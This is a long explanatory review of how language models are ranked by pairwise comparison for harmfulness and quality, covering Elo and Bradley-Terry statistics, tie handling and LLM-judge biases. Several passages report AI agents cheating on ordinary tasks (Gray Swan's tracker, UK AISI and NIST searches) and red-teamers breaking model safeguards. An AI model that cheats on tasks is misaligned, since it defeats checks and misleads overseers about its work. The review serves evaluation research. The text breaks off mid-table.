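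Ma and colleagues average the two measures, intending that a model must rank highly on both to count as robustly harmful. An average doesn't guarantee this, because a model that scores 0.95 on one measure and 0.45 on the other averages 0.70, the same as the most harmful models in the study. Publishing the two measures separately would avoid this problem.

The combined scores also vary widely by category. Grok-4.1-Fast scores 0.87 on help with bypassing AI safeguards but 0.35 on copyright. GLM-5.1 scores 0.91 on financial scams and 0.47 on dehumanizing content. A single overall rank does not show these differences, which matter to a company choosing a model for one purpose.

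### Ranking the failures of a single model

A developer who wants to repair a model needs to know which of its failures are worst. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, used pairwise comparisons to find them. They started with 122,512 responses from eight open models to harmful requests. WildGuard, an automatic classifier, selected 6,380 that were unsafe and answered the request. An LLM judge then compared random pairs of responses from the same model and decided which was more harmful, giving priority to responses that were direct, complete and actionable.

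Elo scores became roughly stable after about 40 comparisons per response, so Canesse and colleagues required at least 50. For each model, they reviewed the 200 highest-ranked responses by hand and kept 50, which produced a collection of 400 serious failures.

An Elo score can be stable without being precise. Canesse and colleagues set K at 40, so each comparison with an evenly matched opponent moves a rating, on average, about 6% of the way towards its long-run value. After 40 comparisons, about 91% of the initial error has gone, which explains why the scores settled when they did. But each new result moves the rating by about 20 points. If the opponents' ratings stay fixed, the rating keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 60 points, however many comparisons follow. A Bradley-Terry fit would have a standard error of about 49 points after 50 comparisons, and that error would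 keep shrinking with more comparisons.

That precision is enough for this purpose. The eight models had an average of about 800 candidate responses each, and the ranking only had to place the worst ones in the top 200, where people would check them. The same precision would not be enough to show that the tenth-worst response was more harmful than the twentieth.

The scores can't show which of the eight models is most harmful. Canesse and colleagues ranked each model's responses separately, so a score of 1,200 for one model's response isn't comparable to a score of 1,200 for another's. The final collection also contains 50 failures per model, regardless of how often each model failed.

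Judging outputs by their practical usefulness influenced which failures ranked highest. Weapons account for 38.5% of the final collection, cyberattacks for 36.0%, and crime, fraud and abuse for the rest. Toxic language would rarely rank high by this criterion, though Anthropic's workers could choose it as the more harmful reply in 2022. People also disagree about what counts as harm, so another group of judges might have chosen different failures.

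### Ranking models by how well they understand harm

*MemeArena* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) ranks 15 models that process both images and text by how well they explain the harm in a meme, so its "harmfulness" ranking doesn't measure how harmful the models' own outputs are. Each model analyses the meme from the viewpoints of three imagined people, whose backgrounds range from highly relevant to unrelated. A panel of four LLM judges combines ideas from these analyses into a shared guideline, then uses it to decide which of two analyses is better. The judging criteria include factual accuracy, relevance and the absence of unnecessary detail.

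Chen and colleagues base the final ranking on a Bradley-Terry fit, counting ties as half-wins. The top-ranked model explains harm best, which would make it a good candidate for moderating social media. It could still produce harmful output, since a model that can explain why a meme is hurtful may also be able to write a hurtful one.

### Why an order has no zero point

Three models that fail on 1%, 2% and 3% of adversarial prompts rank in the same order as three that fail on 40%, 60% and 80%. The top-ranked model in the first group is fairly safe, while the top-ranked model in the second fails on 40% of the prompts.

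The sizes of the gaps don't solve the problem. Suppose two models fail independently with probabilities p and q, and the evaluator drops every comparison in which both fail or neither does. Among the remaining comparisons, the second model's output is the more harmful one with probability

q(1 − p) / (q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)).

Dividing the top and bottom by (1 − p)(1 − q) turns this into the Bradley-Terry formula, with each model's strength equal to its odds of failing, p/(1 − p) or q/(1 − q). The formula depends only on the ratio of the strengths, so multiplying every model's odds by the same number leaves all the gaps unchanged.

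| Failure rates of three models | Gap between first and second, Elo points | Gap between second and third, Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2%, 3% | 122 | 72 |
| 50%, 66.9%, 75.4% | 122 | 72 |
| 40%, 60%, 80% | 141 | 170 |

The first two groups have identical scores even though the safest model fails on 1% of prompts in one and 50% in the other. Under these assumptions, knowing one model's true failure rate would be enough to calculate the other models' rates.

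The combined score of Ma and colleagues only partly avoids this problem because half of it is a win rate. A model with a StrongREJECT score of 0.8 and a win rate of 0.6 gets a combined score of 0.70. If every model's StrongREJECT score halved and the win rates stayed the same, this model's combined score would fall only to 0.50.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, reports absolute rates instead. For cheating, it gives the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The best of the 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists the bottom two as Grok 4.7, at 50.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8%. A difference of one place is therefore almost 12 percentage points at the bottom of the ranking but at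 most 0.3 points between the top two models, since GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1% of runs.

These rates are also uncertain. Faisal reports that each variant of a scenario ran five times and that the interval around Claude Opus 5.5's 4.1% rate is 1.2% to 7.8%. An average over 25 scenarios can hide differences between them. A 4% rate could mean that a model cheats 4% of the time in every scenario, or that it always cheats in one and never in the other 24. The second model would be easier to guard against if users knew which scenario was the problem.

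Absolute rates also depend on how well the evaluator detects failures. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, used an LLM to search records of models' reasoning and actions for cheating. It calls the resulting rates lower bounds because the LLM may miss some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, had people check each case of successful cheating that its tool found, but also warns that the tool may have missed others.

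### When almost every comparison is a tie

The safer two models are, the fewer of their comparisons show which one is safer. Suppose A fails on 1% of 1,000 adversarial prompts and B on 2%, independently of each other. On average, A alone fails on about 10 prompts and B alone on about 20, so about 30 comparisons are decisive. Both models behave safely on about 970 prompts, where the natural verdict is a tie.

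The gap in scores then depends almost entirely on how the evaluator treats the ties. Dropping them leaves a record of about 20 to 10, which is a gap of 122 Elo points. If they count as half-wins, B's output counts as the more harmful one in 50.5% of comparisons, and the gap is 173.7 × ln(50.5/49.5), or about 3.5 points. Davidson's model also gives 122 points because, for a single pair, its ratio of strengths does not depend on the number of ties.

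| Treatment of the 970 ties | Gap in Elo points | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 122 | ±133 |
| Counted as half-wins | 3.5 | ±3.7 |
| Not allowed, so the judge picks at random | 3.5 | ±21.5 |

In all three cases, the margin is larger than the gap, so 1,000 prompts are not enough to show that A is safer. An evaluator would need about 66 decisive comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would take about 2,200 prompts.

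The first two gaps differ so much because they measure different things. When failures are rare, dropping ties gives a gap that depends on the ratio of the failure rates, so rates of 0.01% and 0.02% would still be about 120 points apart, although B would fail only once more in every 10,000 prompts. Counting ties as half-wins gives a gap that depends on the difference between the rates, so 1% and 2% are as far apart as 50% and 51%. A reader who sees only "122 points" or "3.5 points" can't tell how often either model fails.

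Forcing the judge to choose also means that when both models refuse, it has to call one refusal "more harmful", perhaps because of its tone or length. If it picks A's refusal 55% of the time, A gets about 97 more verdicts of "more harmful" than B from these ties, while B gets only about 10 more than A from real failures. A then ranks as the more harmful model, even though it fails half as often.

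Failures are also unlikely to be fully independent, since a prompt that causes one model to fail may cause another to fail too. If A's 10 failures all occurred on prompts where B also failed, B alone would fail on 10 prompts and both would fail on another 10. If the judge called those shared failures ties and the evaluator dropped all ties, B's record would be 10–0 and the gap would be infinite, even though the failure rates would still be 1% and 2%.

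Such low rates are realistic. In Gray Swan's November 2026 red-teaming competition, people broke the safeguards of GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest of 24 models to break, in 0.3% of attempts, and those of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest, in 11.4%. If GPT-6.1 Terra were compared with a model that failed twice as often on the same prompts, and their failures were independent, only about nine of every 1,000 comparisons would be decisive.

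One solution is to remove safe responses before the comparisons, as Canesse and colleagues did with about 95% of theirs. This lets the judge concentrate on the harmful ones. The evaluator must still publish how many responses each model gave and how many were harmful, because the filtered comparisons no longer contain that information.

### Which absolute figures to publish with the ranking

The most important figure is each model's number of harmful outputs, reported with the number of prompts and a margin of error. In the example, A would have 10 failures in 1,000 prompts (95% interval 0.5% to 1.8%) and B would have 20 (1.3% to 3.1%). A model with no failures in 1,000 prompts could still have a true failure rate of about 0.3%. The evaluator should also publish the number of decisive comparisons and how it treated ties, since these determine what a gap in scores means.

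A second failure rate should count only serious failures. If eight of model A's 10 failures gave usable instructions for causing harm, but only two of model B's 20 did, many developers would rather release B. Pairwise comparisons can help measure this rate if the judge compares every output with a fixed reference text that marks the threshold for serious harm. The share of outputs judged more harmful than the reference is then an absolute figure, and the evaluator can reuse the reference for future models.

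Each failure rate should be reported with the number of attempts it covers. If attempts were independent, a 0.3% chance of failure per attempt would become a 4.4% chance of at least one failure over 15 attempts, and an 11.4% chance would become 84%. Real attackers learn from unsuccessful attempts, so rates for repeated attempts should be measured in tests rather than calculated this way.

The evaluator should also report how often the judge or classifier makes mistakes, especially when failures are rare. Canesse and colleagues compared WildGuard's labels with those of three people on 202 responses. WildGuard agreed with the majority on whether a response was a refusal in 92.6% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84. This is good agreement, but WildGuard missed 11 of the 78 refusals, or 14%. At the same error rate, for a model that refused 990 of 1,000 harmful requests, it would count about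 140 refusals as compliance, far more than the model's 10 real failures. When a classifier flags only a few outputs, people can check all of them, along with a random sample of the rest to estimate how many failures the classifier missed.

Finally, the ranking should include the share of harmless requests that each model refuses, because a model that refuses everything would look very safe. Canesse and colleagues tested methods that alter a model's internal activity to make it refuse harmful requests. Two of these methods, AST and AdaSteer, made one of Google's Gemma models refuse 87.1% and 87.6% of harmful prompts. With AdaSteer, the model still answered 86.7% of harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones in wording or structure, but with AST it answered only 28.4%.

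## The quality of the comparisons: human voters and LLM judges

When judges sometimes pick the wrong output at random, the ranking becomes less precise, but more votes reduce the effect of these errors. A consistent bias towards an irrelevant quality, such as length, can put the wrong model first, and more votes don't reduce it.

### How random errors shrink the gaps

Suppose model A's output is the better one with probability p, and the judge reverses the correct verdict with probability e. A wins a comparison either because its output is better and the judge gets it right, or because its output is worse and the judge gets it wrong. Its observed win rate is therefore

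p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p.

If model A leads model B by 100 Elo points, A's output is better 64% of the time. If the judge is wrong in 20% of comparisons, A wins only 58.4% of them, which corresponds to a lead of 59 points. The errors shrink A's margin over 50% from 14 to 8.4 percentage points, a factor of 0.6, so the evaluator needs about 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many votes to detect the lead.

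| True lead in Elo points | Apparent lead, 10% errors | Apparent lead, 20% errors | Apparent lead, 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| 100 | 79 | 59 | 39 |
| 200 | 154 | 112 | 73 |
| 400 | 272 | 187 | 118 |
| Votes needed, compared with a perfect judge | 1.6 times | 2.8 times | 6.3 times |

Judging errors shrink large leads the most. If 20% of judgments are wrong, even a model whose output is always better wins only 80% of its comparisons, so no measured lead can exceed 241 points.

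If every model is compared with the same opponents equally often, errors don't change the ranking as long as the error rate is the same for all pairs and below 50%, but they can change it when the comparison graph is sparse. Suppose D has been compared only with C and is 400 points stronger, while A has been compared only with B and is 200 points stronger. If B is 150 points stronger than C, D should rank 50 points above A. With 20% errors, D appears to be 187 points above C, while A appears to be 112 + 87 = 199 points above C, so A ranks higher. More votes on the same pairs won't correct this, but direct comparisons between A and D would.

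An evaluator who knows e can reverse the formula to recover p. The evaluator can estimate e by having two judges compare the same outputs. If the judges' errors are independent and equally common, they disagree in 2e(1 − e) of cases, or 32% when e is 20%. If the judges tend to make the same errors, they disagree less often and the estimate of e is too low.

### How a bias changes the order

A bias towards longer answers works like a bonus for the model that writes more. In Elo points,

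P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rᵢ − rⱼ + b·xᵢⱼ)/400)),

where b is the size of the bias, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if i's answer is longer and −1 if it is shorter.

Suppose model W is 50 points worse than model V but always writes the longer answer, and the bias b toward longer answers is 100 points. W then appears to be 50 points better and wins 57% of comparisons instead of 43%. After 100 votes, the 95% interval for its win rate is about 47% to 67%, so the order is still in doubt. After 10,000 votes, the interval narrows to 56% to 58%, and the wrong order looks certain.

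The bias puts W ahead of V only because it nearly always helps W. If W wrote the longer answer half the time, it would win 57% of those comparisons and 30% of the others, or 43% overall, almost the same as with no bias. W overtakes V once its answers are longer in about 74% of comparisons. Shuffling the order of the outputs also helps with position bias because each model then benefits equally often, and the bias becomes random error.

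### Human voters

Inattention is the human failing closest to random error. A voter who clicks at random is right half the time, so if 20% of votes are random, e is 10% and a 100-point lead is measured as 79 points. Careful judges can be inconsistent too. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 study in which human assessors scored identical summaries differently.

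Limited expertise is a bigger threat to the ranking order, because voters who can't check an answer may all rely on the same visible clues. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,038 votes from 779 users, who submitted data-analysis tasks and compared the reports of two unnamed models. Three LLM judges then compared 500 of the same pairs, and each agreed with the human vote 66% to 67% of the time. If people and LLM judges erred independently and at the same rate, each would be wrong in about 21% of comparisons.

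Users and the LLM judges disagreed systematically. Users chose the report with more figures in 69.7% of comparisons, while the LLM judges did so in 56.7% on average. In 37 comparisons, the LLM judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 40.5% of these cases, and the LLM judges in 68% to 78%. The sample is small, and the LLM judges themselves decided which report was more correct, so these percentages may overstate their accuracy.

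The choice of judge also affected the ranking. Sun and colleagues fitted separate leaderboards to the human votes and to each LLM judge's verdicts. Spearman correlations between these leaderboards ranged from 0.46 to 0.64, where 1 means the orders match.

Some disagreements between voters reflect different tastes rather than errors. Suppose 60% of voters always prefer A's detailed answers and 40% always prefer B's short ones. A leads by 70 Elo points, the same as if every voter preferred A 60% of the time. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two cases, because voters with settled tastes would repeat their verdicts. If tastes are settled, more careful voting wouldn't change A's lead, and B would still be the better choice for 40% of users.

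The top-ranked model also varies with the reason voters gave for their choice. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first in votes where users cited accuracy, while Claude Opus 5 ranked first overall and in votes where users cited completeness, the most common reason.

### How often LLM judges agree with people

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, the judges matched the expert verdict in 79% to 85% of the comparisons that the experts did not call ties. Cohen's kappa was much lower, at 0.38 to 0.51.

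Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.49 to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. If A, B and tie were equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Ties are a likelier explanation, because the agreement rate excludes them and kappa appears to include them. On the same assumption, a kappa of 0.49 corresponds to about 66% agreement with ties included. Much of the judges' difficulty may therefore be in recognizing when two answers are equally good.

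The same judges differed far more on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were right about 96% of the time, and the weakest was right about 65% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges for agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, so a judge that agrees well with human preferences can still be poor at judging correctness.

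### Position bias

The standard test for position bias is to show the judge the same two outputs in both orders. A judge that picks the same slot both times has reversed its verdict on which output is better. Evaluators report either the share of pairs on which this happens or the net preference for one slot. The net figure can conceal inconsistency, since a judge that picks the first slot both times on 20% of pairs and the second slot both times on another 20% has no net preference but gives inconsistent verdicts on 40%.

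Norman and colleagues found that on MT-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the two slots almost equally often, while Qwen 3 8B chose one of them 69% of the time. Qwen 3 8B also gave nearly identical verdicts when it repeated comparisons, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. Repeating a comparison without swapping the outputs can't reveal position bias, because the judge repeats the same mistake.

LLM judges contradict themselves much more often when the comparisons are harder. Zarei and colleagues had four LLM judges choose between very similar summaries of news articles, without allowing ties. The judges contradicted themselves on 24% to 53% of pairs. In seven of eight settings, they favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first when the article came before the summaries and the second when it came after. This suggests that the layout of the prompt matters more than any fixed preference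 for the first or second summary.

The same judge can also look fair on one task and biased on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose one slot about 54% of the time in the MT-Bench test. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that, on summaries, Haiku picked the second slot in both orders 794 times and the first slot in both orders once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a much weaker preference, at 68 to 38.

Newer models also contradict themselves. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 did so on 55.6% of pairs in one dataset of long texts and GPT-4o-mini on 78.7% in another, compared with the 50% expected if a judge decided every verdict by coin toss.

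### Length and formatting bias

In the summary study, the longer summary won about 74% of the pairs that the judges decided, and winning summaries were on average 13 or 14 words longer than losing ones. A 74% win rate corresponds to an advantage of about 182 Elo points. Not all of that advantage is bias, since a longer summary may contain more useful information.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) separated length from content by pairing answers with padded versions about 2.8 times as long. The formatting test compared the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold text. Each score in the table is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other, so an unbiased judge scores 0.

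| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Formatting had a larger effect than length for every judge except Llama. People may find formatted text easier to read, so Soumik also asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs. They chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

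By contrast, Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 of their judges, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which strongly favoured padded answers in Soumik's test. A correlation across ordinary answers combines the effect of length with real differences in quality, and the two can cancel out. Matched pairs are therefore a better test of bias, though ordinary answers better show how much it matters in a particular evaluation.

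### Self-preference

An LLM judge may favour its own answers because they are better, so a test of self-preference needs to control for quality. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 medical questions and then rank all eight answers to each. For each answer, the researchers subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it from the average rank given by the other seven. A positive result means that the model ranked its own answer more favourably than the others did.

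All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. A model that the others ranked in the middle would judge itself better than about 67% of its rivals instead of 50%, a gain of about 126 Elo points. If all eight models judge and their verdicts count equally, this advantage falls to about 0.15 places. The bias appeared even though the main test hid which model wrote each answer, so hiding the models' names doesn't solve the problem. Revealing the names reduced the bias by 0.094 places.

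A judge can favour its own writing without recognizing it. A model that treats a particular warning as essential will include it in its own answers and reward other answers that include it. This could also explain why some judges favour similar models, a finding that *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites from earlier research.

Other studies have found less self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that a judge often chooses its own wrong answer because it can't solve the question and is guessing. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how much less often the judge chose the replacement. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.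 *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten judges and found no significant self-preference after controlling for quality.

Guessing alone wouldn't explain the medical results. A judge that ranked answers at random would place its own in the middle on average, which would raise a weak model's ranking but lower a strong one's. The models that Roytburg and colleagues tested were also older. The safest design is still to exclude a model's verdicts on its own answers, but this doesn't remove a judge's preference for models similar to itself.

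### The Comparative Trap

In 2024, some researchers suspected that direct comparison itself made LLM judges more biased. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of choosing the better of two outputs. In one, the judge saw both together and picked a winner. In the other, it scored each output separately, and the higher score won.

The evaluation used ordinary answers from MT-Bench and 319 adversarial pairs from a test called LLMBar. In each adversarial pair, one output followed the instruction and the other looked more polished but did not follow it. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the human label.

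| Judge | Adversarial pairs, scored separately | Adversarial pairs, compared directly | MT-Bench, scored separately | MT-Bench, compared directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Direct comparison was better on ordinary answers and worse on the adversarial pairs, where GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than chance, which means that the polish of the flawed outputs misled it. Jeong and colleagues also read the explanations for 100 wrong verdicts and found that 64 accurately described the output the judge chose, including its flaws.

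The PREPAIR method has the judge analyse each output separately and then use both analyses to compare them. It raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on adversarial pairs from 36.1% to 54.2%, but GPT-4o's only from 85.9% to 86.2%. On MT-Bench, it made GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 slightly less accurate.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, confirmed the main finding with four open-weight judges. They rewrote the answer a judge had rejected so that it sounded more assertive, elaborate or flattering, without changing its facts. The judges reversed their preference in about 35% of cases when they compared the two answers directly, but in only 9% when they scored each answer separately.

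Separate scores are stable partly because they often tie. When two answers followed an instruction equally well, separate scoring gave a tie 85% to 93% of the time, and direct comparison only 2% to 7%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Its two judges gave the competing answers average scores that differed by less than 0.4 points out of ten, but they still picked winners in direct comparisons, and those winners often changed when the comparison was repeated.

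Some other evidence favors direct comparison. Liu and colleagues, who proposed transitivity as a test of judges, found that rankings from direct comparisons matched human judgments better than separate scores did. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites earlier work in which adversarial responses fooled separate scoring more easily than direct comparison. In the 2024 results, the disadvantage of direct comparison was 16 points for the weakest judge but only two for the strongest. The problem therefore matters most for weaker judges and for pairs in which the worse answer looks more impressive. Scoring a sample of outputs separately is an easy way to check for it.

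### Swapping the order and allowing ties

The usual way to correct for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. This can produce many ties. In *WARP* (2026), which used this method to compare generated text, 46% to 71% of comparisons ended in ties, depending on the judge and the setting.

Some of those ties discard useful evidence. The judges in *Tampered ML* (2026) had to choose between a research design and a version with a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes chose correctly in only one order, which would be recorded as a tie. In those cases, its explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw 92% of the time, according to another LLM that knew the flaw.

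Zarei and colleagues let the judge call a tie itself and had it assess the summaries on each criterion before giving a verdict. Together, these changes reduced contradictions between the verdicts given in the two presentation orders by 44% to 65%. This measures consistency, not accuracy, so a judge that called every pair a tie would score perfectly.

Soumik measured LLM judges' agreement with human labels on 400 MT-Bench comparisons. Swapping the order of the two answers raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement by 4.7 percentage points. With a scoring rubric and step-by-step reasoning added, the gain was 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.5 for Claude Sonnet 4. The improvements for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the benefit may come from ties, because the human labels include them and swapping makes the judge return more of them.

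Judging one prompt with the answers in both orders costs about as much as judging two prompts once each. If prompts are plentiful and position decides fewer than half of the verdicts, judging each prompt once, with the answers in random order, gives a more precise win rate between two close models for the same money. Neither approach corrects biases that don't depend on position, such as a judge always preferring the longer answer, which produces the same verdict in both orders.

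### Style control

In style control, evaluators estimate the effects of length and formatting together with the models' scores. They add a term for each feature to the Bradley-Terry formula, like the length term in the earlier example, and fit its size to the votes. The adjusted scores then estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

Suppose W writes the longer answer in 80% of its comparisons with V. W wins 57% of those, which looks like a 50-point lead, and 30% of the rest, which looks like a 150-point deficit. The midpoint, −50, is W's true rating relative to V, and half the difference, 100 points, is the size of the length bias. If W's answer were always longer, only the first figure would be available, and it would be impossible to separate skill from length using just the votes between these two models.

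Sun and colleagues applied this method to their users' votes, using nine features of the reports and the models' work. The report with more words won 68.3% of comparisons, but word count had no clear effect once the other features were included. The number of figures did have a clear effect. A one-standard-deviation increase in the difference in figure count multiplied a report's odds of winning by 1.68, equivalent to about 90 Elo points.

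The formula can't show whether that preference is a bias. A figure may be decoration or the clearest way to present a result, and adjusting for it removes the credit in both cases. Style control also doesn't adjust for features that the evaluator didn't measure, such as a confident tone.

Evaluators who can control how the models write can reduce differences in length before judging. Zarei and colleagues made the models revise their summaries until nearly all were within 10% of a target length. The longer summary's win rate fell from 74% to 57%. This method works for summaries but would be a poor test of models that users expect to choose their own length.

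### Weighting judges by reliability

A ranking algorithm can also estimate how reliable each judge is and give better judges more influence. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, add an ability θₖ for each voter k to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(i beats j, according to k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

A voter with a high ability θ nearly always chooses the model with the higher score. At θ = 0 the votes are random, and a voter with a negative θ tends to choose the weaker model. The algorithm estimates the scores and abilities together. Reversing the sign of every score and every ability would fit the votes equally well, so the method requires the abilities to add up to 1, which assumes that most people vote responsibly.

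On real Chatbot Arena votes, the new method lowered the average squared error of the predictions from 0.1234 to 0.1208, a change smaller than the uncertainty of either figure. The benefit was clearer in simulations where Liu and colleagues randomized or reversed some people's votes. The method reduced the resulting inconsistency in the ranking to 30% of its level under ordinary methods, and it identified the altered voters with at least 90% accuracy.

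The method needs many votes from each person. Liu and colleagues kept only voters with at least 50 votes, which left 42 people and 4,321 of about 33,000 votes. In addition, the method's measure of ability, θ, is really a measure of agreement with the other voters. If most voters reward padding, a careful voter who penalizes it gets a low θ, which strengthens the bias.

*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar method for a jury of LLM judges. Each judge gives a probability that one output is better, and the method averages this probability over both orders of the outputs to reduce position bias. The formula then divides the score gap by a number σₖ that is larger for less consistent judges. The algorithm estimates these numbers from the comparisons, without human labels.

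They tested eight small open models on summaries and chatbot replies that people had already rated. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between the jury's rankings and the human ratings.

| Way of combining the judges | Summaries | Chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| Bradley-Terry, all judges equal | 0.494 | 0.585 |
| Bradley-Terry, each judge calibrated on human labels | 0.502 | 0.584 |
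| Bradley-Terry, estimated reliability for each judge | 0.505 | 0.598 |

Most of the improvement over averaging comes from the Bradley-Terry fit, and the reliability estimates add about 0.01. On the summaries, the best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, reached 0.504. The jury's main advantage there is that an evaluator without human labels wouldn't have known to choose Gemma.

On the summaries, judges' estimated reliability also correlated more strongly with how rarely their preferences formed cycles (0.90) than with their agreement with people (0.72). Qian and colleagues warn that if most judges consistently favour longer answers, the final ranking may keep that bias.

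### Calibration on human labels and shared biases

Human labels can reveal errors that the LLM judges share. The calibration in the table adjusts each judge's probabilities so that outputs given a 70% chance of being better win about 70% of human comparisons. It doesn't change which of two outputs a judge prefers. It raised the correlation by less than 0.01 on summaries and made no real difference on chatbot replies, even though Qian and colleagues fitted it to the same data they used for testing.

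Liu and colleagues found a similar limit with separate scores. Adjusting LLM judges' scores to match the overall distribution of human scores reduced the average error from 1.62 to 1.16 on a set of stories but raised it from 0.78 to 0.86 on summaries. They concluded that the judges had different standards from people, not just a habit of giving high or low scores.

Prediction-powered ranking uses human comparisons to correct the win rates directly, so it can remove a bias that every LLM judge shares, provided that the human and LLM comparisons cover the same kinds of prompts and outputs. Any bias in the human labels remains. If users reward attractive figures over correct analysis, an LLM judge calibrated on their votes will learn to do the same.

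Adding judges helps only if their errors differ. If five judges each make independent errors in 20% of comparisons, a majority vote is wrong in about 6%, but if they all make the same errors, it is wrong in 20%. In Soumik's test, four judges from three different companies strongly preferred Markdown, so a panel of them would usually have agreed on the formatted answer. Soumik found this bias by using pairs with identical content, for which the correct verdict was known in advance. Comparing the judges' verdicts with one another would not have exposed it.

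## Whether the preferred model is the safer one

In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the preferences of doctors, who can check a medical answer better than most voters, follow safety closely. More than 736 clinicians compared answers from 13 language models. The researchers concluded that even experts' preferences are a poor guide to safety. Their data support a narrower claim, that a high preference ranking is not evidence that a model rarely gives harmful answers.

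### Two measures from the same clinicians

On a platform called MOOVE, each clinician read two answers to a clinical question, without seeing the models' names, and chose the better one. The preference ranking comes from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to 26,804 of these votes.

Clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria. A −2 is a severe failure, meaning the answer is dangerous or materially misleading. A −1 means the answer has notable problems and could mislead, 0 is mixed, +1 is good, and +2 is strong. Elhassan and colleagues treat harmlessness and accuracy as the main safety criteria and count any rating of −1 or −2 as a failure, so an 18% failure rate may include answers that weren't dangerous.

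The table shows the 12 models for which they publish results, in order of preference.

| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures | Also judged on images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% | No |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% | No |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% | No |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% | Yes |
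| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% | Yes |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% | No |
| Qwen-VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% | No |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% | Yes |

The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, has the highest harmlessness failure rate, at 18.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, in second place, has a rate of 7.2%. Clinicians liked the two almost equally. The gap of 0.09 between their preference scores means GPT-OSS would win about 52% of comparisons with Gemini.

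### How often votes contradict the safety ratings

For 5,168 comparisons, Elhassan and colleagues could check each vote against the same clinician's ratings of both answers. They report that, depending on the criterion, clinicians rated the answer they chose worse than the other in 2.1% to 4.0% of votes, and no better in 39.0% to 46.0%. The second range includes ties, which the next table shows separately.

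| Criterion | Chosen answer rated higher | Same rating | Chosen answer rated lower | Votes for the higher-rated answer, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 93% |
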